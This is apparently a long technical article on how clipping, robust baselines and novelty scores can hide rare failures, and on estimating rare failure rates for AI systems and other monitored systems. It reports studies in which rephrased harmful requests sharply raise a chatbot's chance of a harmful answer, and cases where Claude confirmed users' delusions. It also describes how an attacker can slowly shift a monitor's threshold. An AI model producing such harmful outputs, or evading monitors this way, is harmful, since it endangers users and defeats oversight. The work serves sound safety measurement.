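The robust baseline detected many more anomalies in the first two tests but also produced more false alarms. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose from about 0.41 to 0.58 in the capacity test and from about 0.42 to 0.71 in the user-behaviour test. In the third test, both versions scored about 0.98.

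Nearly all the improvement in the capacity test came from system readings such as processor use, where the average F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.76. For business readings such as tweets per minute, it rose only from 0.39 to 0.40. Masking probably explains the difference, because outliers distort a baseline less when there are fewer of them. Hochenbaum and colleagues found that anomalies typically made up less than 5% of system readings and less than 1% of application readings.

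The gains in recall are less certain than they look, because the engineers responsible for each service chose the thresholds for counting an alarm as correct. In one system series, the robust version found every anomaly, but only 26% of its alarms were correct, while the ordinary version found 5% of the anomalies with no false alarms. In another comparison, the ordinary version flagged 1.11% of a series and the robust version flagged 29.68%. Hochenbaum and colleagues consider the higher figure correct, but a pattern that covers almost a third of the data might instead be a second kind of normal behaviour.

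### When failures contaminate the training data

More complex detectors also perform worse when their examples of normal behaviour contain failures. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. They contaminated the supposedly normal training data in several ways, such as adding readings recorded during attacks.

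Three detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours were among the best on clean data, with F1 scores of about 0.85 to 0.88. Each lost more than 0.64 in F1 in its worst test, because an attack no longer looks unusual once the training data contain several like it. The minimum covariance determinant method lost only 0.126.

However, methods not designed to be robust sometimes did better. Ordinary principal component analysis, which summarizes the measurements with a few combinations of them, lost 0.045. It also scored 0.81 on clean data, compared with 0.73 for the minimum covariance determinant, the lowest of the 11. The test covered only one dataset, and Ozbek and colleagues did not tune every detector equally. They also set every alarm threshold using clean, labelled data, which many operators don't have.

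*Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) supports the main finding with a larger comparison of detectors on 47 datasets. Among the existing methods, a nearest-neighbour detector did best when the reference data were clean. Isolation Forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the others, did best when the reference data were contaminated. Operators often don't know whether their reference data are clean, so a detector's score on clean data is a poor reason to choose it.

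Detectors that use only the rank of a reading have a similar problem. A *conformal* detector compares a new reading with n reference readings and calculates

p = (1 + number of reference readings at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

A monitor can compare each new reading with a set of reference readings and raise an alarm if p is small enough, where p is the share of all the readings, including the new one, that are at least as extreme as the new one. With 999 normal reference readings, a failure more extreme than all of them has a p of 0.1%. If ten of the 999 are undetected failures at least as extreme as the new one, p is 1.1%, and an alarm set at 1% does not go off. Clipping only the reference readings, at a cap below all the failures, would bring p back to 0.1%. But any new normal reading above the cap would also get a p of 0.1%, so the cap would in effect become the alarm threshold, and the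 1% setting would no longer control the rate of false alarms.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) confirms on real data that contamination makes these detectors too cautious. Its Label-Trim method uses an outlier detector and a limited number of human labels to remove outliers from the reference set, which substantially increased the share of outliers detected. The labels matter because automatic trimming would also remove normal extremes. SPOT's threshold can drift downwards for the same reason.

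Clipping gives little protection against someone who distorts the baseline slowly. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, describes an attacker who knows that a monitor updates its threshold. The attacker feeds the monitor false readings just inside the normal range until the threshold has moved far enough to let a real attack through. None of those readings is extreme enough to clip. An operator could catch the drift by also comparing new readings with a fixed, early baseline.

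### False alarms on heavy-tailed readings

A robust baseline can produce many false alarms when normal readings are heavy-tailed. For the Pareto delays used earlier, with a tail exponent of 1.5 and a smallest value of one second, the median is 1.59 seconds and the MAD multiplied by 1.4826 is about 0.69 seconds. An alarm set three of these spreads above the median has a threshold of about 3.65 seconds, which 14% of normal delays exceed. A day with 10,000 normal delays would therefore produce about 1,400 false alarms, compared with about 13 if the delays followed a bell curve.

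The tail itself is the cause, not distortion by outliers. The median and MAD describe the bulk of the readings and depend very little on how far the tail extends. Rousseeuw and Hubert point out that the ordinary boxplot rule has a similar weakness and typically flags many regular readings when a distribution is asymmetric, and they describe a version that adjusts for skewness.

The multiplier of 1.4826 is also correct only for a bell curve. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which uses battery data, found that this value produced more false positives than one calculated for the data's own distribution. An operator with heavy-tailed readings can avoid most of the problem by using the median and MAD to track the bulk of them and setting the alarm threshold from a high quantile or a fitted tail.

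### Clipping the score

If the operator caps scores below the alarm threshold, the alarm can never go off. A cap above the threshold keeps every alarm but gives the worst failures the same score as milder ones that also exceed the cap. This matters when reviewers don't have time to check every alarm and start with the highest scores.

Clipping can hide a rare failure when the alarm depends on an average of many scores. Suppose a monitor averages 1,000 scores every hour, ordinary uses score 1, and the alarm goes off when the average exceeds 2. Without clipping, one score above 1,001 is enough to set it off. With scores clipped at 50, each failure adds at most 49 to the total, so it takes at least 21 failures in the same hour.

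Clipping may be what the operator wants if most huge scores come from logging faults, but it would be a bad choice if a single failure can empty a customer's bank account. An operator who needs to catch both widespread problems and single severe failures can set one alarm on the clipped average and another on individual unclipped scores.

### Clipping the reported average

Clipping can also hide failures that the monitor has recorded correctly. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uses fail with a loss of 500 each, and every other use has a loss of 1. The table shows how three averages change when failures become twice as common or each failure's loss becomes ten times as large.

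| Situation | Mean | Mean with losses capped at 50 | Mean winsorised at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 failures at a loss of 500 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 200 failures at a loss of 500 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 failures at a loss of 5,000 | 6.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The winsorised mean does not reflect the failures at all. Only 0.1% of uses fail, so the 99th percentile is 1, the value of an ordinary use, and winsorising lowers every failure's value to 1. The mean would stay at 1.00 until more than 1% of uses failed, ten times the original rate. The 99th percentile would then be 500, and the winsorised mean would jump to about 6.

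The fixed cap hides the change in severity but not the change in frequency. A rise from 1.05 to 1.10 is easy to detect, even though it looks trivial on a chart. If failures occur independently, their number typically varies by about 10 from one batch of 100,000 uses to the next, which moves the capped mean by about 0.005. Doubling the failure rate moves it by 0.05, ten times as much. The raw mean rises by 0.5 but typically varies by 0.05, so it is no better for detecting the doubling.

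When losses are heavy-tailed, the capped mean is clearly better at this. Suppose the average loss per failure is still 500, but the losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5 and a minimum of about 167. In roughly one batch in 50, a single failure will produce a loss above 50,000. That raises the raw mean by at least 0.5, as much as a doubling in the number of failures would, so an operator watching the raw mean can't easily tell one very large loss from a doubling in failures.

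The capped mean avoids this confusion because every failure causes a loss above 50, which the cap reduces to exactly 50. It therefore rises only with the number of failures, and its typical variation is still 0.005. This works only if the cap lies between the ordinary losses and the losses from failures. If many ordinary uses also caused losses above 50, the capped mean would partly reflect those uses rather than failures.

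The two figures suggested earlier, the number of readings the cap changes and the share of the total loss it removes, would show the rise in severity. Originally, the cap changes 100 readings and removes 30% of the total loss. If the number of failures doubles, it changes 200 readings and removes 45%. If each failure instead causes ten times the loss, the cap still changes 100 readings but removes 83%.

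### The Antarctic ozone hole

The best-known story about software that hid extreme readings is that of the Antarctic ozone hole. A NASA satellite had measured ozone over Antarctica since 1978, but British scientists working from the ground published the discovery first, in May 1985. According to the usual story, NASA's software had discarded the low values as errors. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a page in a collection of statistics teaching examples, notes that people often tell the story as a warning about the treatment of outliers.

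Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, investigated whether the story was true. He published a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who called it a myth and blamed it on a colleague's wrong answer in a television interview. McPeters wrote that the software never simply threw data out, but flagged questionable values. It flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of overhead ozone, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

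The data from October 1983 were the first to fall below that limit over a large area. NASA was many months behind and did not process them until the middle of 1984, when the team noticed a sudden increase in flags. In case the satellite was faulty, the team compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station's readings were a normal 300 units where the satellite had measured less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

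Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add that the team found the problem within hours of processing the data. New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its results to a conference scheduled for the following August. The British paper appeared before the conference.

The usual story is partly true. The software calculated ozone from standard profiles covering 200 to 650 units and could not reliably process values far outside that range. Bhartia and McPeters themselves write that this caused a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. The team had to extend the profiles before it could map the hole. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, calls the usual story "mostly true, but not quite" and blames poor communication between research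 groups more than overconfidence in algorithms.

Joseph Farman, who led the British team, gave a more critical account in an oral history quoted in the comments on Schmidt's article. He recalled that NASA had flagged something like 70% of the October data, but that nobody was looking at the flags or had been told about them. The NASA accounts come from people defending their own work, but the December 1984 conference summary is good evidence that the NASA team knew about the low values before the British paper appeared. Farman thought they knew by about January 1985.

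The flags therefore alerted the team, but late, and most of the remaining delay came from a faulty check. Because NASA had kept the original measurements, it could reprocess them once it trusted them. If the software had replaced every value below 180 with 180 and discarded the originals, the team could still have seen that an unusually large area was at the limit, but not how low the ozone had fallen.

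## Do failures sit in extreme or unusual inputs?

There is good evidence from several kinds of system that a small share of inputs causes most failures. The claim that those inputs look unusual is much weaker, because many of the riskiest inputs look ordinary. This matters because clipping can hide a failure only if the failure produces an extreme reading, and a monitor that flags unusual inputs can find a failure only if an unusual input causes it.

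### A few risky inputs or many

Suppose two chatbots each answer a million requests a day and fail about 100 times. Chatbot A fails with probability 0.5 on 200 of its requests and never fails on the rest. Chatbot B fails with probability one in 10,000 on every request.

Chatbot A's operator can look for something the 200 requests have in common, then block similar requests or send them to a person. A filter that flagged exactly those 200 would catch every failure. No such filter can help with chatbot B, because any 1% of its requests contains about 1% of its failures. Its operator has to monitor the answers instead, or make the model safer on all requests.

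An operator who doesn't know which situation applies can repeat the requests that failed. If p is the failure probability of a request, the chance that a failed request fails again is

average of p² / average of p

A request that has failed once fails again with probability 0.5 on chatbot A and one in 10,000 on chatbot B. If the operator repeats 20 failed requests once each, about ten will fail again on chatbot A, and almost certainly none will on chatbot B. Real systems are usually somewhere in between. If half the failures came from requests with a failure probability of 0.5 and the other half from a tiny risk spread over all requests, about a quarter of the failed requests would fail again when repeated.

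### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how widely failures were spread across the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the benchmark they also used to test importance sampling. For each request, they collected one answer with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

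| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on five requests when it gave one greedy answer to each, but on nearly three quarters of all the requests when it had 10,000 attempts at each. Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but it failed on more after 1,000 answers per request.

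These figures show that most requests can produce a failure, but a few requests could still cause most of the failures. Suppose five of the 313 requests fail half the time and another 227 fail once in 1,000 answers. If users send all the requests equally often, the five cause more than 90% of the failures. If the developer fixes those five, the other 227 can still fail, but a new test that randomly samples one answer to each request has an 80% chance of finding no failures.

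The judge's mistakes could also inflate the figures in the right-hand column. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make a safe model appear to fail on 63% of requests. But the judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes can't explain most of Llama's 74.0% unless it makes them more often on Llama's answers.

All 313 requests ask for something harmful, so the experiment shows only how failures are distributed within one small category of use. Angell and colleagues expect most ordinary prompts to have a negligible chance of producing even flattery or made-up facts. If one request in 1,000 to a real service is harmful and other requests almost never fail, nearly all failures will come from the harmful requests. The operator could then use a classifier that recognizes harmful requests to narrow the search, but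 would still have to read the answers to find the ones that failed.

### Small changes in wording

The experiment with 25 rewrites of each request shows how hard it can be to recognize a risky input. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer it harmfully about once in 7 million attempts. The estimate rose to about one in 700 for the riskiest rewrite, which changed "How can I" to "What strategies can I employ to" and "because of" to "on account of".

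Another request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. One rewrite was the riskiest for two models, raising the probability from about one in a million to 19% on Phi-4 and from 0.02% to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B. A different rewrite was the riskiest for Llama-3.1-8B. These rewrites were the most harmful of 25 attempts, so a typical rewrite would change the risk less.

A filter that looks for strange vocabulary or extreme length would be unlikely to treat these rewrites differently from the originals. The risk is concentrated in particular phrasings that have no obvious distinguishing feature. A tester who can collect 10,000 answers would usually learn more from 400 answers to each of 25 wordings than from 10,000 answers to one.

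### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Earlier research on medical imaging provided evidence that failures concentrate in particular groups of cases. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) describe *hidden stratification*, in which a model can perform well on average but badly on an unlabelled group of patients. This happens because one training label often covers cases that look different and have different medical consequences. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups.

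For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs might learn to recognize the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. Suppose 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs in the test images already have a tube. If the model detects 95% of these cases but only 75% of the untreated ones, its overall detection rate is 91%, yet it misses a quarter of the patients who still need treatment. Their images aren't extreme or unusual, and they lack the tube that makes the other cases easy to detect.

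Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three methods to find such groups. Experts can add the missing labels and measure performance on each group, or look for patterns in the model's errors. An algorithm can also cluster the cases without labels, and even simple clustering methods helped.

Later researchers developed training methods that improve performance on the group where the model does worst, rather than average performance. The standard method, GroupDRO, requires a group label for each training example. Newer methods need fewer labels. Some, for example, give more weight to examples on which the model performs poorly. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) explains that the problem persists because models rely on shortcuts, such as artefacts from a particular hospital, so failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups. The information developers have about each image doesn't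 always identify these groups. The paper proposes a method called CAPRA for exposing them when that information is missing or incomplete.

An operator can apply the same idea to a chatbot by calculating a separate failure rate for each language, topic or type of customer. But these rates are noisy when the groups are small, and the worst of many noisy rates will look bad by chance. Suppose there are 100 groups with 100 reviewed cases each, and the true failure rate is 5% in all of them. The worst observed rate will typically be about 11%. The operator should therefore check an apparently bad group on new cases before acting.

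### Rare situations on the road

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, makes the best-known argument that rare situations dominate risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that developers may never achieve acceptable safety by driving until a failure occurs and then fixing it. "Heavy tail" here refers to the number of kinds of rare event, not the size of a reading. Each kind may be extremely unlikely, but there can be so many that their combined risk is large.

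Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise 100 times per million miles, and engineers permanently fix each kind of surprise after it first occurs. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once per million miles on average, five million miles of driving will remove more than 99% of the risk. But if there are a million kinds, each occurring once per 10 billion miles, the same driving will remove only 0.05% of the risk, and halving it would take about 7 billion miles.

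In a more recent article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that a surprise can be a combination of familiar things. A car may have learned to recognize pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but what it should do depends on how they are combined. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round.

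Koopman defines an edge case as anything underrepresented in the training data, and says that if a car without an equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case. Attributing such failures to edge cases therefore doesn't help an operator find them. A monitor needs to detect an edge case before the failure, or at least without using the fact that a failure has happened.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has recently had failures in both unusual and familiar situations. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 vehicles, filed on 30 April 2026, over software that could let the cars slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Flooded roads are unusual, and Waymo responded by adding more weather-related limits on where and when its cars drive.

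School buses caused more persistent trouble, even though they are familiar. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars sometimes passed buses with flashing red lights after slowing or stopping. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road-safety regulator opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said its fix was complete. The Austin school district alone had recorded 19 violations. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

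Road works also caused repeated failures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo's cars have driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It stopped using freeways nationwide after California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

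In May, Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, the 11 incidents amount to about one in 260,000 trips. But a monitor would also need to know how often the cars met a closed lane. If that happened once in 1,000 trips, the cars failed at about one in 260 closed lanes, a rate a thousand times higher than the rate per trip.

Averages can hide failures that are concentrated in particular situations. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is correct, the cars could still be worse than people at stopping for school buses.

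The recalls are good evidence that failures recur in particular situations, and weaker evidence for Koopman's view that failures come from countless different surprises. However, a regulator can order or request a recall only after a pattern emerges, so even many one-off failures with different causes would rarely lead to a recall.

### How much a novelty score can find

A *novelty score* measures how far an input is from the system's training data. A high score can predict failure even when most failures occur on ordinary inputs, because novel inputs are rare by definition. The table shows the share of failures a monitor would catch by flagging the most novel 1% of inputs.

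| Failure rate of the most novel 1%, compared with other inputs | Share of all failures caught |
|---|---|
| The same | 1% |
| 10 times as high | 9% |
| 99 times as high | 50% |
| 1,000 times as high | 91% |

A tenfold difference in risk would be impressive for a novelty score, and reviewers would find failures much faster by checking flagged inputs than by checking inputs at random. But 91% of failures would still come from unflagged inputs. A low failure rate among unflagged inputs therefore doesn't prove that they contain few failures.

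The type of score matters too. Koopman describes training data with two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road lies between them and may cause trouble because the car has to treat it as either dry or wet. Suppose half the training data have a wetness near 0 and half near 10. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 5, so a monitor that counts standard deviations from the mean gives a road with a wetness of 5 a score of zero. A monitor that measures the distance to the nearest training example would flag the road as unusual.

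Unusual combinations of features are harder to monitor. Just 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, so a monitor that flags every new combination may flag most inputs. A monitor that checks each feature separately would miss the construction worker holding a stop sign.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that distance-based scores detect stark outliers but are poor at detecting subtle differences in how an image was taken, which can make a model less accurate without triggering an alarm. Clustering images by the model's internal representation may not help either, since training tends to make the model insensitive to such differences. These points come from the paper's review of earlier research, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of novelty and error on the same images.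 Asadi's tests of anomaly scores, discussed earlier, don't provide that comparison, because a model doesn't necessarily get anomalies wrong.

A model's own confidence is another possible signal. Robotaxis depend on it to determine when to request help from a remote human assistant. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases and considers the problem far from solved. If a car's confidence is wrongly high, it won't request help, and a monitor that records only low-confidence events will miss the failure.

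Some failures barely depend on the input. A novelty score couldn't have found the erratic compiler bug that Anthropic described in 2025, because the same prompt could work on one run and fail on another, and its score would be the same both times.

### Published rates of rare harm in chatbots

Two developers have published rates of rare and worrying conversations in real use, and these rates depend heavily on what each developer counts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of mental distress. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, estimates how often the company's Claude chatbot might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions.

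| What the developer counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI: signs of suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.05% of messages |
| OpenAI: possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
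| Anthropic: evidence that a user's view of reality was distorted | 0.048% of conversations |
| Anthropic: signs of severe user vulnerability | about 0.3% of conversations |

The figures of 0.07% and 0.076% measure different things. OpenAI's rates are shares of users, most of whom may have received a good answer, so they aren't failure rates. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it doesn't say how common such responses were before or after.

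OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. Automated grading rated 92% of the responses as compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Even clinicians disagreed about what counts as a failure, agreeing only 71% to 77% of the time when they rated the same responses.

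The rates of distress depend on OpenAI's detector. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small changes in measurement can greatly affect rates this low. The article doesn't report what share of cases the detector finds, and the detector could miss people who express distress indirectly. The 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent includes only explicit signs, whereas the message rate also includes implicit ones.

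Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe reality distortion includes confirming a delusion or providing fabricated information.

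The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations that had at least moderate signs of trouble. If it lost severe cases at the same rate, the true rate of severe reality distortion would be about 0.084% instead of 0.076%. Errors in the second step could matter more. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but that would include moderate cases rated as severe. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the model rated 5% of them as severe, those errors alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05%.

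Sharma and colleagues also analyzed each conversation in isolation. A user might act on bad advice and never mention it, so the researchers think their rates of actual harm are probably underestimates. Like OpenAI's detector, their classifier could find only the kinds of harm its designers had described.

Risk varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for any of the study's three kinds of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Requests for relationship advice aren't unusual, so a topic label would probably help a monitor more than a novelty score. But topic alone can't identify the failures, because more than nine in ten conversations about relationships showed no moderate or severe potential.

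There is also some evidence that extreme readings, such as very long conversations, are linked to failures. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, and most groups of conversations with reality distortion got worse as they went on. OpenAI tests long conversations separately because it has found them particularly challenging. An operator could easily record the number of exchanges in each conversation and review more of the longest ones.

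User ratings could mislead a monitor. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. An operator who reviewed only the lowest-rated conversations would tend to miss them.

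## How far can an estimate reach beyond the data?

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen uses of a system and find no failures. The failure rate may be zero, but it could also be one in 20,000, because at that rate 61% of samples this size would contain no failures. The sample limits how high the rate could plausibly be, but it provides much less information about how much harm an unseen failure would do or what kind of input would trigger it.

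### The rule of three

If each use fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers check n uses and find no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no failures in 10,000 uses, the limit is 3 in 10,000, so a service with 10 million uses a day could have up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, reviewers would have to check 30 million uses, or three days of traffic, without finding a failure. If they find one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

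The rule requires reviewers to recognize every failure. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. The rule also requires the uses to be independent and to come from the same mix as future ones. If all 10,000 came from 100 customers, and failures depend mostly on the customer, the sample may provide little more information than 100 independent uses, and the limit could be as high as 3%. Evidence about an old version of a model applies to a new one only if the two behave alike.

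### Averages with no upper limit

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often failures happen, but not on how much each one costs. Suppose ordinary uses of an agent lose $1 on average, with a standard deviation of $1, and one use in 10 million loses $10 million. The rare loss raises the true average from $1 to $2.

A sample of a million uses has a 90% chance of missing the event. The operator would then calculate an average of about $1, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 cents. If the event appears once in the sample, the average is about $11, so the estimate is almost never close to the true average of $2.

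Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no formula can solve this problem without further assumptions. Suppose someone claims that their method for calculating a 95% upper limit on the average loss works for every distribution with a finite mean. Suppose also that, on ordinary losses, the method gives a limit below $100 at least half the time.

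Adding an event that 99% of samples miss can still raise the true average above $100 if the event is expensive enough. The samples that miss it look the same as before, so the method still gives a limit below $100 about half the time. Each of those limits is wrong, although the method should be wrong at most 5% of the time. The same argument works for any other finite amount, so a method that meets the 5% requirement must report an infinite limit at least 95% of the time. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies the result to upper limits on losses that can't be negative.

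Collecting more data eventually makes the usual margin of error accurate for any given distribution with finite variance, but the number of readings needed depends on events that the operator may not have seen.

A lower limit on the average loss is easier to set than an upper limit. If at least 1% of uses lose $100 or more, the average loss must be at least $1, however large the rarest losses are. Limits on quantiles also need no assumption about losses beyond those in the sample. By the same calculation as the rule of three, an operator can be 95% confident that at most 3 in 10,000 future readings will exceed the largest of 10,000 past ones. But CVaR is the average loss in the worst cases, so an upper limit on it does need such an assumption.

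### Assumptions that restore a limit

*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) reviews standard upper limits on an average, from Bernstein's in 1924 to Maurer and Pontil's in 2009. They all require an assumption beyond non-negative losses. Some assume a known range, and others a known limit on the variance or on the tail.

A maximum loss is the easiest assumption to use. If no single use can cause a loss above B, losses larger than any in the sample add at most 3B/n to the average, with 95% confidence. In the example with a million uses and a maximum of $10 million, they could add as much as $30 to the average. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) describes an interval that is valid at any sample size for readings between 0 and 1. If every reading is 0 and the whole 5% error allowance is on the upper side, the interval's upper limit is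 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact form of the rule of three.

An operator can sometimes make this assumption true. If an agent can't spend more than $1,000 in one run, and losses can't exceed what it spends, then after 10,000 runs, losses larger than any seen so far add an average of at most 30 cents per run. Clipping the recorded losses at $1,000 doesn't provide this protection, because it limits only the average of the clipped values.

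A known limit on the variance also works. In the example, the true standard deviation is about $3,160, although most samples give an estimate of $1. An operator who knew the true figure could use Chebyshev's inequality to calculate a margin of error of about $14, which is wide but valid. The operator can't get the limit from the sample, because a sample that misses the rare event also underestimates the variance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that such a limit must be known in advance, and that the interval widens without bound as the limit on the standard deviation grows. The guarantee for median-of-means also requires a known limit, because it states the error as a multiple of the true standard deviation.

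The third option is to assume a shape for the tail, as peaks over threshold does. But the assumed family may fit poorly further out, and an operator who estimates the shape from data must allow for this. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) proves that no interval can be both as short as possible and reliable across a broad family of tails without accounting for the worst-case bias. It sets an upper limit on that bias and widens the interval to match.

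### Three errors in a forecast

Jones and colleagues' failure forecast also assumes a tail shape, because it extends a straight line through the ten highest test scores. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits this forecast's error into noise, curvature of the tail, and kinds of input missing from the test.

The forecast would contain random error even if the tail were perfectly straight. It treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but by chance that score might be a one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 event. On average, these chance errors make the forecast too high. When a deployment is 100 times as large as the test and the tail is straight, the average overshoot is about a third of the true increase in the highest score. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. A different rule for assigning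 ranks to the scores can remove the average overshoot, but individual forecasts would still be too high or too low by chance.

A straight-line extrapolation overshoots the highest scores if they rise more and more slowly as the number of queries grows, and undershoots them if they rise faster and faster. A more flexible tail model can reduce this error if it fits the data well.

A missing kind of input makes the forecast too low. If a risky kind makes up a share e of all queries, the chance that a test of m queries contains none while a deployment of n queries contains at least one is

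(1 − e)^m × [1 − (1 − e)^n]

Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. Changing the forecasting method won't help, because two models can behave identically on common prompts and very differently on rare ones, and a test with only common prompts can't distinguish them.

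Checking that test queries generally resemble real ones doesn't ensure that their highest scores will be similar. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be arbitrarily similar by two standard measures of overall difference and still have very different highest scores in a large enough deployment. A limit on how much the tails differ would be more useful. If scores above every high level are at most ten times as common in real use as in the test, the tester can compensate by forecasting for ten times as many queries.

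### Eleven models on toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in the collection and measured the probability that each of eleven models would begin its answer with an offensive word. The models came from two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Each forecast used 44 test prompts, and they repeated the forecast for 200 random draws at each deployment size.

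For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest probability in the deployment was between 5 times the forecast (Gemma 3 1B) and 246 times the forecast (Gemma 3 27B), but neither model family showed a consistent trend with model size.

Choosing each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger than usual. The tests were also smaller than those of Jones and colleagues, who used at least 100 queries. An offensive first word doesn't necessarily mean the rest of the answer is harmful.

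Larger tests gave different results. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts from WildChat, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including answer length and a classifier's toxicity rating. For a score based on offensive first words, with deployments ten times as large as the test set, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores level off near a maximum while the line keeps rising, but their checks did not confirm this.

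### What remains of the original claim

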